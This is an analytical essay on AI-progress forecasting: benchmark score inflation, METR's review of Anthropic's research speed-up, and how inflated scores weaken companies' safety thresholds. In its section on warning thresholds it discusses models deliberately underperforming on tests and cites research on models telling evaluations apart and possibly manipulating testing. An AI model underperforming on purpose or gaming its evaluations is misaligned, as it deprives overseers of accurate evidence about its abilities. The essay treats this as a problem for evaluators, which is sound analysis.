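The 2025 scenario AI 2027 relied on Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, which extends RE-Bench scores to 1.5 and then adds time for the remaining gaps to a superhuman coder. The added time allows for work that RE-Bench leaves out. They also dropped the environment on which a model reliably cheated, but they did not adjust for models that reach 1.5 partly by training on similar tasks.

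If such training brings the score of 1.5 forward by six months without adding any skill, the forecast date for the superhuman coder also comes out six months early, since the estimates for the gaps start from an agent as skilled as its score suggests. The error doesn't grow after saturation, because the forecast no longer uses RE-Bench. It relies instead on judgment about the gaps, which has its own problems but doesn't depend on the slope of an inflated trend.

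*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* calls the AI 2027 scenario the best-researched argument for short timelines, though its author expects substantially longer ones. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that nobody has sped up limit how much faster the whole job can go. This is a reason to take the gaps seriously, since a company whose agents excel only at tasks with a scorer would still have to wait on everything else.

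The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later switched to METR's time horizon. Witkin quotes the group as calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The group's newer model estimates when the horizon will be long enough for an "automated coder", an AI system that could take over all of an AI company's coding. In the group's April 2026 update, its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, brought his median date for the automated coder forward from late 2029.

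A forecaster using this method can allow for inflation in two ways. One is to require a longer horizon before counting a model as an automated coder. Naam, who is otherwise critical of such forecasts, credits the AI 2027 team with recognizing that benchmark times might differ a lot from times in real work. The other is to assume a longer doubling time than the measured one. One of the forecasting model's developers used 5.5 months when the recent trend looked faster, which would offset some of the growth in inflation, whether or not that was the intention.

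In the invented example, the true wait is 32 months, and neither correction alone moves the forecast that far. Raising the target from 167 hours to 668 cancels the fourfold inflation and moves the forecast from 13.5 months to 21.5. Correcting only the doubling time moves it to 20 months.

The AI Futures model can also let each doubling take less time than the one before, since better AI may speed up research. This makes the model more sensitive to changes in training. If score inflation accelerates, the measured trend curves upward, and a forecaster could mistake the curve for AI starting to speed up research and extrapolate from it.

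Some forecasters convert an index of many benchmarks into a time horizon. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump in ECI score between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the horizon. That gives Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of 87 hours, up from 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If a third of the jump came from gains specific to the benchmarks, the same calculation would give 45 hours. METR's figure for Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, is compatible with both.

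In Import AI in May 2026, Jack Clark put the chance of AI R&D without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He based this estimate on results from CORE-Bench, MLE-Bench, PostTrainBench, software repair, writing GPU routines and Anthropic's speed-up test. He also cited an experiment in which AI agents beat a method designed by Anthropic's researchers on an AI safety problem, though only at small scale. He acknowledges that every benchmark has its own flaws and says he cares about the trend across all of them.

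That trend is a reasonable guard against flaws in a single benchmark, but not against training on automatically scored tasks if that training raises most of the scores at once. Clark says GPU routines suit AI unusually well because the results are easy to verify, but the results in most of his other examples are easy to verify too.

His treatment of SWE-bench is the weakest part. He calls it a reliable proxy for coding ability and cites a rise from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% for Mythos Preview. The later score appears to come from SWE-bench Verified. To reach 93.9% there, a model would have to pass at least 51 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty, and models sometimes pass those from memory.

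Clark also has evidence that doesn't come from benchmarks, so training for them can't inflate it. For example, he has observed that most people he meets at frontier companies now code entirely through AI. He doesn't claim that the scores measure all of research. He thinks AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but is unsure how much of the research it can do.

His forecast depends on the idea that this may not matter much. He thinks AI mostly advances through unglamorous work, in which someone makes a system larger, sees what breaks, fixes it and repeats. If so, engineering benchmarks cover most of what a company needs to automate. He gives little evidence that AI can be inventive. In one project, mathematicians tried a Gemini model on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting.

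Clark gives a 60% chance but doesn't say how much of the remaining 40% reflects doubts about the scores. A forecast is easier to correct when it separates those doubts from others. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt expects AI by the end of 2026 to have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Yet he puts the chance of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, less than half of Clark's figure for nearly the same event. Evidence that training had inflated scores on checkable tasks would change Greenblatt's forecast less than Clark's, because Greenblatt already expects AI to do far better on those tasks than on the rest of research.

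### Whether reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost

Even when the scores are accurate, a trend can mislead if whatever drove it can't continue. Some forecasters made this argument about reinforcement learning in early 2026. METR's time horizons had begun to double about every three and a half months, compared with every seven months before 2024, and companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning.

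Companies could scale up reinforcement learning quickly at first because it used a small part of their training budget. Suppose a company uses 99 units of computing power for all its other training and 1 unit for reinforcement learning. Raising the 1 to 10 increases the total by only 9%, but raising the 10 to 100 increases it by 83%. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. If its rapid growth caused the faster progress, progress should slow again.

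On this view, the boost is a one-time gain. Two years of doubling every three and a half months leaves horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven. The models would keep that advantage, but horizons would go back to doubling every seven months. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 167-hour one would then take 24 months instead of 12.

The same spending pays for training on tasks like those in the benchmarks, so part of the boost could be specific to the benchmarks rather than real skill. Either way, the fast doubling time is the wrong one to extend. Correcting it is enough if the boost was all real skill, but if some of it was benchmark-specific, the starting point is also too high.

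The ECI also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, so the boost was not limited to METR's coding tasks. This is only mild evidence that the boost reflected real skill, because the index is itself built from benchmarks. The predicted slowdown had not appeared in METR's results as of November 2026, when horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. The forecasters expected it in late 2026 or 2027, so they could still be right, but the longer the fast pace lasts, the less plausible it is that cheap growth in reinforcement learning was the main cause.

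Epoch AI tests for changes in the pace of progress by fitting eight curves to each set of scores, the simplest being a straight line. It repeats the test with four ways of choosing data points, including one meant to keep more frequent model releases from looking like faster progress. This kind of test can show that a trend changed, but explaining why requires information about how companies trained the models, which they rarely share.

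### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR obtained such information from one company, Anthropic, where its staff worked from August 12 to October 29, 2026. In findings published on November 5, they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the estimate very uncertain and thinks the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

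The main evidence that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It combines benchmark results by the same method, but *Claude Mythos #3*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that it also includes non-public benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The data include models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training finished between July and October. They affect the acceleration estimate, which the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put at 1.7 before METR added the newest models.

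METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few contributions on its own.

METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks, and without some of the models. Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that nearly every version still showed progress at about twice the earlier rate, so one odd benchmark or one lucky model probably didn't produce the result. The check is less informative about training that raised scores on most benchmarks together, because every subset would then show the same acceleration.

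Readers can't examine most of the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR says the company removed most of what METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists the missing parts: estimates of acceleration in training, a breakdown of progress into computing power, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and an analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

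Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help other companies accelerate too. That may well be true of the details of training, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold a simple number, such as how much the bend shrinks on tasks unlike those Anthropic trains on.

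### Toby Ord's 1.4 and the replies

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same index differently. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. A straight line fitted through a short series with a jump in it will be too steep. After allowing for the jump, Ord gets an acceleration of 1.4.

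In round numbers, if Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and then gained 19, progress was 1.9 times as fast. If 5 of those 19 points came from a one-time jump, the underlying pace was 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Ord's reading therefore implies a jump worth about half a year of progress at the old pace.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | AECI, without the newest internal models |
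| METR, index only | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | AECI, with the newest internal models |
| METR, overall | about 2 (1.3 to 3) | all its evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |
| Ord | 1.4 | AECI, allowing for a jump at Mythos |

Ord's figure is below the interval for the index but inside METR's overall range. The figure doesn't contradict the interval, which assumes the pace changed once, in October 2025, and covers uncertainty about the slope but not the possibility that a slope is the wrong description.

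The newer models are some evidence against a pure jump. As thezvi points out, the released models alone could fit a step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the unreleased ones don't. If the pace had returned to normal after Mythos, adding later models should have lowered the estimate of 1.7, but it rose to 1.9. Ord's 1.4 is still compatible with that rise, because it includes some real acceleration after the jump.

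Rodriguez reports a different reply from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who says the index was never METR's main reason for its conclusion and is just the part of the evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. METR confirms that the hidden evidence made it take the estimate of two more seriously. This is a fair defense of METR, but anyone who can't see that evidence has to decide how far to trust METR. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which helps its credibility.

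Whether progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4 or 1.9 changes a forecast by only a few months. If the horizon would take 20 months to go from 16 hours to 167 hours at the old pace, it would take about 14 and a half months at 1.4 times that pace and just under 11 at 1.9 times. Whether the speed-up keeps growing matters much more. Rodriguez describes two years of progress fitting into one year, then six months, then three, and thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Such forecasts extrapolate the acceleration as well as the current pace, so an inflated estimate of the acceleration would distort them more than it would distort an estimate of the current pace.

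Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong and called it a big update toward superintelligence within one to two years.

### Catching up, or less tuned to the tests

Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. Rodriguez writes that METR suggests this may be because Anthropic was catching up or because its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

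Naam favors the explanation that Claude was catching up. In the spring he placed Mythos on Epoch AI's index and found that it broke the trend of Anthropic's earlier models but not that of the industry. Claude had gone from well below OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, uses the same comparison to argue that Mythos was close to trend, and he attributes much of the recent progress to tools and harnesses instead of larger models. Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's comparison was meaningful. The newsletter thezvi defended comparing Mythos with earlier Claude models, because it should share the weaknesses that had lowered their scores on the index. By the newsletter's argument, if Mythos no longer scores below its real ability, the trend has changed.

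The suggestion about tuning could support either side. If Anthropic's models have always been less tuned to the tests, their trend is sound, and the industry comparison is unfair to Anthropic because its rivals' scores contain more benchmark-specific gain. But if Anthropic used to do less of this training and has since caught up with its rivals, part of its acceleration is benchmark-specific gain. The suggestion alone doesn't show which happened, because METR compared companies with each other, while the bend is a change in one company's scores over time.

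METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, Infobae reports. A slow baseline makes any later speed-up look larger. If the normal rate were 20% higher, the speed-up would be about 1.6 times instead of 1.9.

### Whether a change in training could produce the bend

Let e be the share of the index's earlier rise that was benchmark-specific gain, and r the share of its recent rise. Then

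true speed-up = 1.9 · (1 − r) / (1 − e)

Training for the tests affects the estimated speed-up in skill only if its share of progress changed. With a share of 20% in both the earlier and recent periods, the speed-up is still 1.9. If the share had started at zero, it would have to reach 26% to lower the speed-up to Ord's 1.4, and 47% to eliminate the speed-up completely. If it had started at 20%, it would have to reach 58% to do so. A company that cut the share from 20% to zero would have a higher true speed-up, about 2.4.

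A rise to 26% is easy to imagine. The bend begins a month after The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments. Infobae notes METR's warning that the index measures easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. RL environments are also easiest to build for those tasks. The private benchmarks in AECI protect against leaked answers, but offer little protection against training on many similar tasks.

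A rise to 47% is harder to believe, because it would mean that nearly half of what Anthropic's models gained on the index in a year was useless elsewhere. Several kinds of evidence that don't depend on benchmarks suggest otherwise, though each is weak.

By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) applies standard economic models of production to this increase and concludes that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. Training for benchmarks can't inflate a count of merged code, but the result assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and AI-written code may be neither. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and doubling researchers' output doesn't double the company's rate of progress.

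In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model claimed an even larger gain, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain may not speed up the whole company.

Revenue is another rough check, since a model that did well only on tests would be hard to sell for long. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, overall growth rises toward tenfold even if neither company speeds up. The revenue figures suggest that the models are useful outside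 tests, but they are poor evidence of acceleration.

In mathematics, benchmarks may be understating progress rather than inflating it. Rodriguez cites METR's observation that improvement in AI's mathematics scores hasn't sped up much, although AI has begun to help solve famous problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. However, a few famous results can't establish a rate of progress, and mathematical proofs are easier to check than most AI research.

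Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to examine the suggestion that Anthropic was catching up or less tuned to the tests. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it. Naam cites an analysis by two other economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That doesn't make the acceleration less real, but if spending caused much of it, the faster pace will last only as long as spending keeps growing at the faster rate, whereas an acceleration caused by AI doing research could sustain itself.

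Training for the tests therefore probably didn't produce the whole bend, but it could have raised the measured speed-up from something like 1.4 to 1.9. Anthropic could narrow this down by splitting the benchmarks in its index into those that resemble its training tasks and those that don't, and publishing the speed-up for each group. If the two were about the same, a change in training would be a poor explanation. If the speed-up were 2.5 in the first group and 1.2 in the second, forecasters would have good reason to stop extending the combined line. McCandlish has said Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing.

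## What inflated scores do to warning thresholds

A forecaster extending a trend needs to know how fast scores are rising. A company with a safety threshold only needs to know whether its models have crossed it, because crossing it triggers a safeguard, a delay or a closer look. A tiny error in the score can change that answer if the model is close to the threshold, but even a large error makes no difference if the model is far from it.

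### What the companies' thresholds require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version in force since July, Anthropic can reach its AI R&D threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or AI progress could undergo a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

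- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall capabilities. It compares this with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
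- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a combined ninefold increase in scale. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold increase. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the input to research seldom yields twice the progress.

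The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The higher level requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels, one for substantially accelerating AI progress and one for being able to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost. Both companies may have changed the wording since.

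None of these definitions includes a benchmark or a score. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. But scores matter as evidence. A low score on a test like RE-Bench is a reason to think that a model can't replace researchers, and it is hard to measure "overall capabilities" without an index built from benchmarks, such as Anthropic's AECI. Inflated scores are most likely to affect the judgment when the threshold is low. Training for the tests could plausibly raise the measured speed-up from a true 1.4 to 1.9, close to Anthropic's threshold, but could hardly raise it to OpenAI's factor of five.

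Anthropic has made the consequences of crossing a capability threshold less strict. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting those safeguards in place and confirming through a further assessment that the model didn't need stronger ones. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic has since replaced this binary trigger with more flexible responses, partly because competitors might not stop.

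At the AI R&D threshold, Anthropic now plans ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and public reports with outside review. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but doesn't commit to adopting them alone. Anthropic therefore has to do less than it used to after an alarm, whether the alarm is true or false.

### An invented alarm

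Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a high benchmark score sets off an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, the alarm goes off for 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones. An alarm therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 50%. The alarm stays silent for 820 models, of which ten are dangerous, so silence lowers the probability to 1.2%.

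Now suppose that developers train their models on similar tasks, and the alarm goes off for half of the safe models. It then goes off for 540 models, of which only 90 are dangerous. An alarm now raises the probability of danger only to 17%, which makes it much weaker evidence. When no alarm sounds, the probability still falls to 2.2%, which is almost as reassuring as before.

Training would probably raise the scores of dangerous models too, which makes the absence of an alarm even more reassuring. If the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of equal width, the original alarm threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average safe model and 1.28 below the average dangerous one. Raising every score by 1.28 standard deviations triggers the alarm for 50% of safe models and 99.5% of dangerous ones. The absence of an alarm then lowers the probability that a model is dangerous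 to about 0.1%, since a model that still scores low after training is very unlikely to have much undetected skill.

An evaluator who knew the size of this shift could restore the original test by raising the warning threshold by the same amount. In practice, evaluators don't know the size, and it differs between developers.

Even a 17% chance of danger may justify action. A safeguard is worth its cost if

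p · H > C

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H is the harm the safeguard would prevent in that case, and C is what the safeguard costs. At 50% the harm has to be more than twice the cost, and at 17% more than six times. For a catastrophe, six times the cost of a safeguard is a low bar. A cheaper response is to test the model again. If a second, independent test has the original error rates, another alarm raises the probability from 17% to 64%. If developers have trained for the second test as well, and it also goes off for half of all safe models, the probability rises only to 26%.

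### When a low score fails to reassure

METR designed RE-Bench so that a low score would be reassuring. Inflation doesn't undermine that, but other problems do.

One is weak elicitation, where the evaluator fails to bring out what the model can do. For example, changing the harness nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. In METR's first RE-Bench experiments, most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but the agents submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as the human experts and occasionally found a very good one. When asked to write a fast GPU routine, OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a solution that beat those of all nine experts. An evaluator who ran each agent only once could easily have missed these solutions.

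If a poor setup halves the share of dangerous models that set off the original alarm, from 90% to 45%, a model that doesn't set it off has a 6.4% chance of being dangerous instead of 1.2%. Training on similar tasks improves the test in one respect, by making evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous model this way, because a model that has practiced the format needs less help from them.

The arithmetic is the same if half of the dangerous models score low on purpose. A model would have to recognize the test and have some reason to fail it. Recognizing tests is becoming easier. In METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor report having AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This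 isn't evidence that any model has used that ability to fail a test. Still, Anthropic writes in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and that by the time AI does much of the company's research, analysts should consider whether AI systems have tampered with key evidence.

Deliberate failure and inflation push a score in opposite directions. A middling score could come from a weak model with a lot of practice or from a strong one that is deliberately underperforming, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone.

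A benchmark can also leave out the skill that matters. Toner and colleagues arrange AI research tasks on a four-rung ladder: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. They warn that signs of progress there may appear only shortly before full automation, and suggest watching how quickly models climb the lower rungs. Inflated scores would make that speed harder to judge too, since developers can most easily train for the rungs that have benchmarks.

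A low score is still useful evidence that a model can't replace researchers, even if the benchmark leaves out some research skills. A model that can't get an experiment to run is unlikely to direct a research program. But an AI system can speed up research without replacing anyone. METR found that AI mainly assists Anthropic's staff, yet probably accounts for most of the company's speed-up. Scores on a test of whether agents can do research alone could therefore stay low throughout the acceleration, even with a good harness and a model that tries its best. This is the most serious weakness of a low score for thresholds that concern the pace of progress.

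The table compares these cases, using the same starting probability of 10%:

| | Alarm for dangerous models | Alarm for safe models | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound test | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Inflation of safe models' scores | 90% | 50% | 17% | 2.2% |
| Equal inflation of all scores | 99.5% | 50% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Weak elicitation or deliberate failure | 45% | 10% | 33% | 6.4% |
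| Test that measures an irrelevant skill | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Saturated test | 100% | 100% | 10% | no silence |

### Alarms that never stop

Once every new model scores above the warning threshold, the test can no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. A score above the threshold therefore leaves the probability of danger at 10%, and the company needs other evidence to argue that its models are safe.

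Training for the benchmark makes models reach the alarm level sooner. If that level is three points above today's best model and growing skill adds one point a year, the test will remain useful for three years. If training for the test adds another half point a year, models will reach the alarm level after two. During the third year they will still lack the skill that the alarm level was meant to represent, but the test can no longer show that. A harder benchmark would show it again, until developers train for that one too.

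Repeated false alarms could also teach people to ignore the test. Three alarms in a row would all be false about 13% of the time with the sound test in the example, and 58% of the time with the inflated one. After three false alarms, people would be right to trust the test less, but a fourth would still raise the probability of danger from 10% to 17%, so it would be a mistake to treat it as meaningless. False alarms are also hard to recognize afterwards. If a company adds safeguards and nothing goes wrong, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked.

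When scores are inflated, people have a respectable reason to dismiss an alarm. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants who expected AI progress to level off and those who expected an explosion could both explain away contrary evidence. The first group can say that the tasks AI has mastered are unusually easy to define and check, so rapid progress on them only brings the next obstacle closer. The second can blame a model's failure on poor software tools that developers will soon fix. Either explanation may be correct in a given case. But without a measurement of benchmark-specific gain, people can use the first explanation to dismiss any alarm, including a true one.

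### The evidence that replaces scores

Companies have turned to evidence from their own research, and staff surveys are the quickest kind to collect. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&amp;D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR (2026) considered the survey results in Anthropic's report little evidence of the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

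The October surveys pointed the other way. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's staff claimed a twelvefold productivity gain with the best internal model, double what they had claimed a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Training a model for benchmarks doesn't directly change what employees say, but a company can choose what to ask, whom to ask and when. Employees may also know which answer would delay a launch.

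Records of how a company uses AI are harder to distort than benchmark scores. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how large and complex the delegated tasks are, how often people review or intervene in them, and what share of improvements would merit naming an AI system as first author. They also suggest comparing the computing power used for experiments designed by people and by AI. Rodriguez cites Anthropic's own figure that the share of its research work Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter in August.

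Such measures can also become targets. A manager can raise the share of AI-led work by splitting projects into small pieces that suit an agent, or lower it by requiring a human signature on each piece. Some measures also change late. Toner and colleagues point out that a company might sideline its researchers well before it changes whom it hires or dismisses.

Anthropic also looks at the slope of its capability index, but this is a return to benchmark scores in another form. It adds a further choice, the date at which the analyst decides that the trend changed. Forecasting AI Futures gives two of the company's estimates from the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April:

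| Start of the faster trend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

One figure is below Anthropic's threshold of two, and the other is more than double the threshold. The first is the better guide because the second depends on a single jump over two months. But a company that can choose the date after seeing the scores can often choose whether its figure is above or below the threshold.

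Outside assessors can question such choices and are the best of these replacements, but they depend on the company for access. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. METR said Anthropic gave it unprecedented access to internal data, but Anthropic decided what readers could see. An assessor that might lose access after a harsh report has some reason to soften it. METR's findings about Anthropic show no sign of this, and the pressure would be weaker if companies couldn't choose their assessors.

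### Anthropic's threshold decision

Anthropic's statements about its own threshold changed within three months. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the company's risk report, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and successive versions of the filing for its stock market debut:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Progress has sped up by less than a factor of 2 |
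| October 26 | First filing | It might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact |
| November 2 | First amendment | This has already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

METR published its review of the August report on November 5, between the two amendments. It had seen the unredacted version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the figures there, so "less than a factor of 2" was literally true. But METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner says that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not.

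The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, as the wide interval around METR's later estimate shows. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the Opus 5.5 system card, about six weeks before METR's report. With evidence this imprecise, a company can defend saying for months that the threshold has or hasn't been met, and which it says depends on where the burden of proof lies. In August, Anthropic treated the threshold as unmet until the evidence showed otherwise.

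The definition leaves room for disagreement too. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, Anthropic is right at the threshold of a doubling when compared with the old pace alone. But the policy includes a comparison with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, which would put the pace without AI at 1.2. The current pace is only 1.7 times that. On this strict reading, with AI's share unchanged, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought after reading her colleagues' findings and the policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

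Anthropic based its November determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects of future models, rather than on what it has observed in current ones. This is compatible with the previous day's system card, which concerns a single model. The policy allows for this because it covers expected doublings as well as observed ones. Covering expected doublings matters because, as Zinner explains, by the time a trend in benchmark scores shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. A high score for one model, by contrast, can warn of what that model might do next.

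A warning based on expectations comes earlier but is harder to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it redacted its forecasts from METR's report. If Anthropic extrapolated from inflated scores, its expectations are inflated too.

Going by the invented example, inflation should cause false alarms. In its filing, Anthropic describes something closer to a late alarm, since it admits that it recognized an earlier acceleration only afterwards. The measurements may still have been inflated. A measured speed-up of 1.97 might correspond to a true one of 1.5, in which case the company was right in August and sounded a false alarm in November. Or the true figure might already have been above 2 in the summer. The public evidence doesn't settle which is true, but it does show that a threshold can fail because people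 judge slowly or reluctantly, even when scores are more likely to be too high than too low.

The stock market filing may have affected what Anthropic disclosed. A company about to sell shares has a legal reason to tell investors about serious risks and a commercial reason to advertise fast progress. The risk report had no comparable investor audience. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

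At first Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, it had written in the first amendment that it didn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. It was also considering changes to its policy to preserve human control.

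On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced more concrete steps. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay. It is unclear whether the threshold did, but thresholds exist to trigger precautions like these. If Anthropic really is progressing at twice its old pace, a six-week delay postpones about as much progress as it used to make in three months.

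### The case for required disclosure

Nearly everything known about the August denial and its reversal comes from documents Anthropic chose to publish, a filing that securities law required, and assessors the company invited. Toner and colleagues call public information about AI R&D automation in general patchy. Companies have little incentive to spend money collecting it, some of it is commercially sensitive, and they may release whatever supports the story they want investors to hear. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 require some openness about frontier models, but as of January 2026 neither revealed much about how far companies had automated their research.

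Toner and colleagues therefore list disclosure of key indicators among the options for governments. Disclosure could be voluntary or mandatory, with companies giving detailed figures to the government in confidence and more general ones to the public. In the United States, the government might use existing powers such as the Defense Production Act to require the confidential disclosures. They mark two indicators inside companies as both especially valuable and easy to collect now: measurements of how fast AI research is progressing, and researchers' own impressions. They also suggest stronger protection for whistleblowers, because most existing laws cover reports of illegal conduct, and a company could automate its research recklessly without breaking any law.

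They do not recommend making disclosure mandatory, because the workshop's participants disagreed about it. Some who had worked in government said that companies already share information informally and might share less if lawyers had to approve every disclosure. A law could also keep requiring indicators after they go out of date. Companies might also start to manage the required numbers, as they do benchmark scores. These objections are weaker after Anthropic's reversal than they were in January, because informal sharing did not give the public an accurate picture in August. Amodei now calls for laws that require risk assessments, independent testing, and evaluators with the same access as employees. His proposal would let regulators block a model's training or internal use as well as its release.

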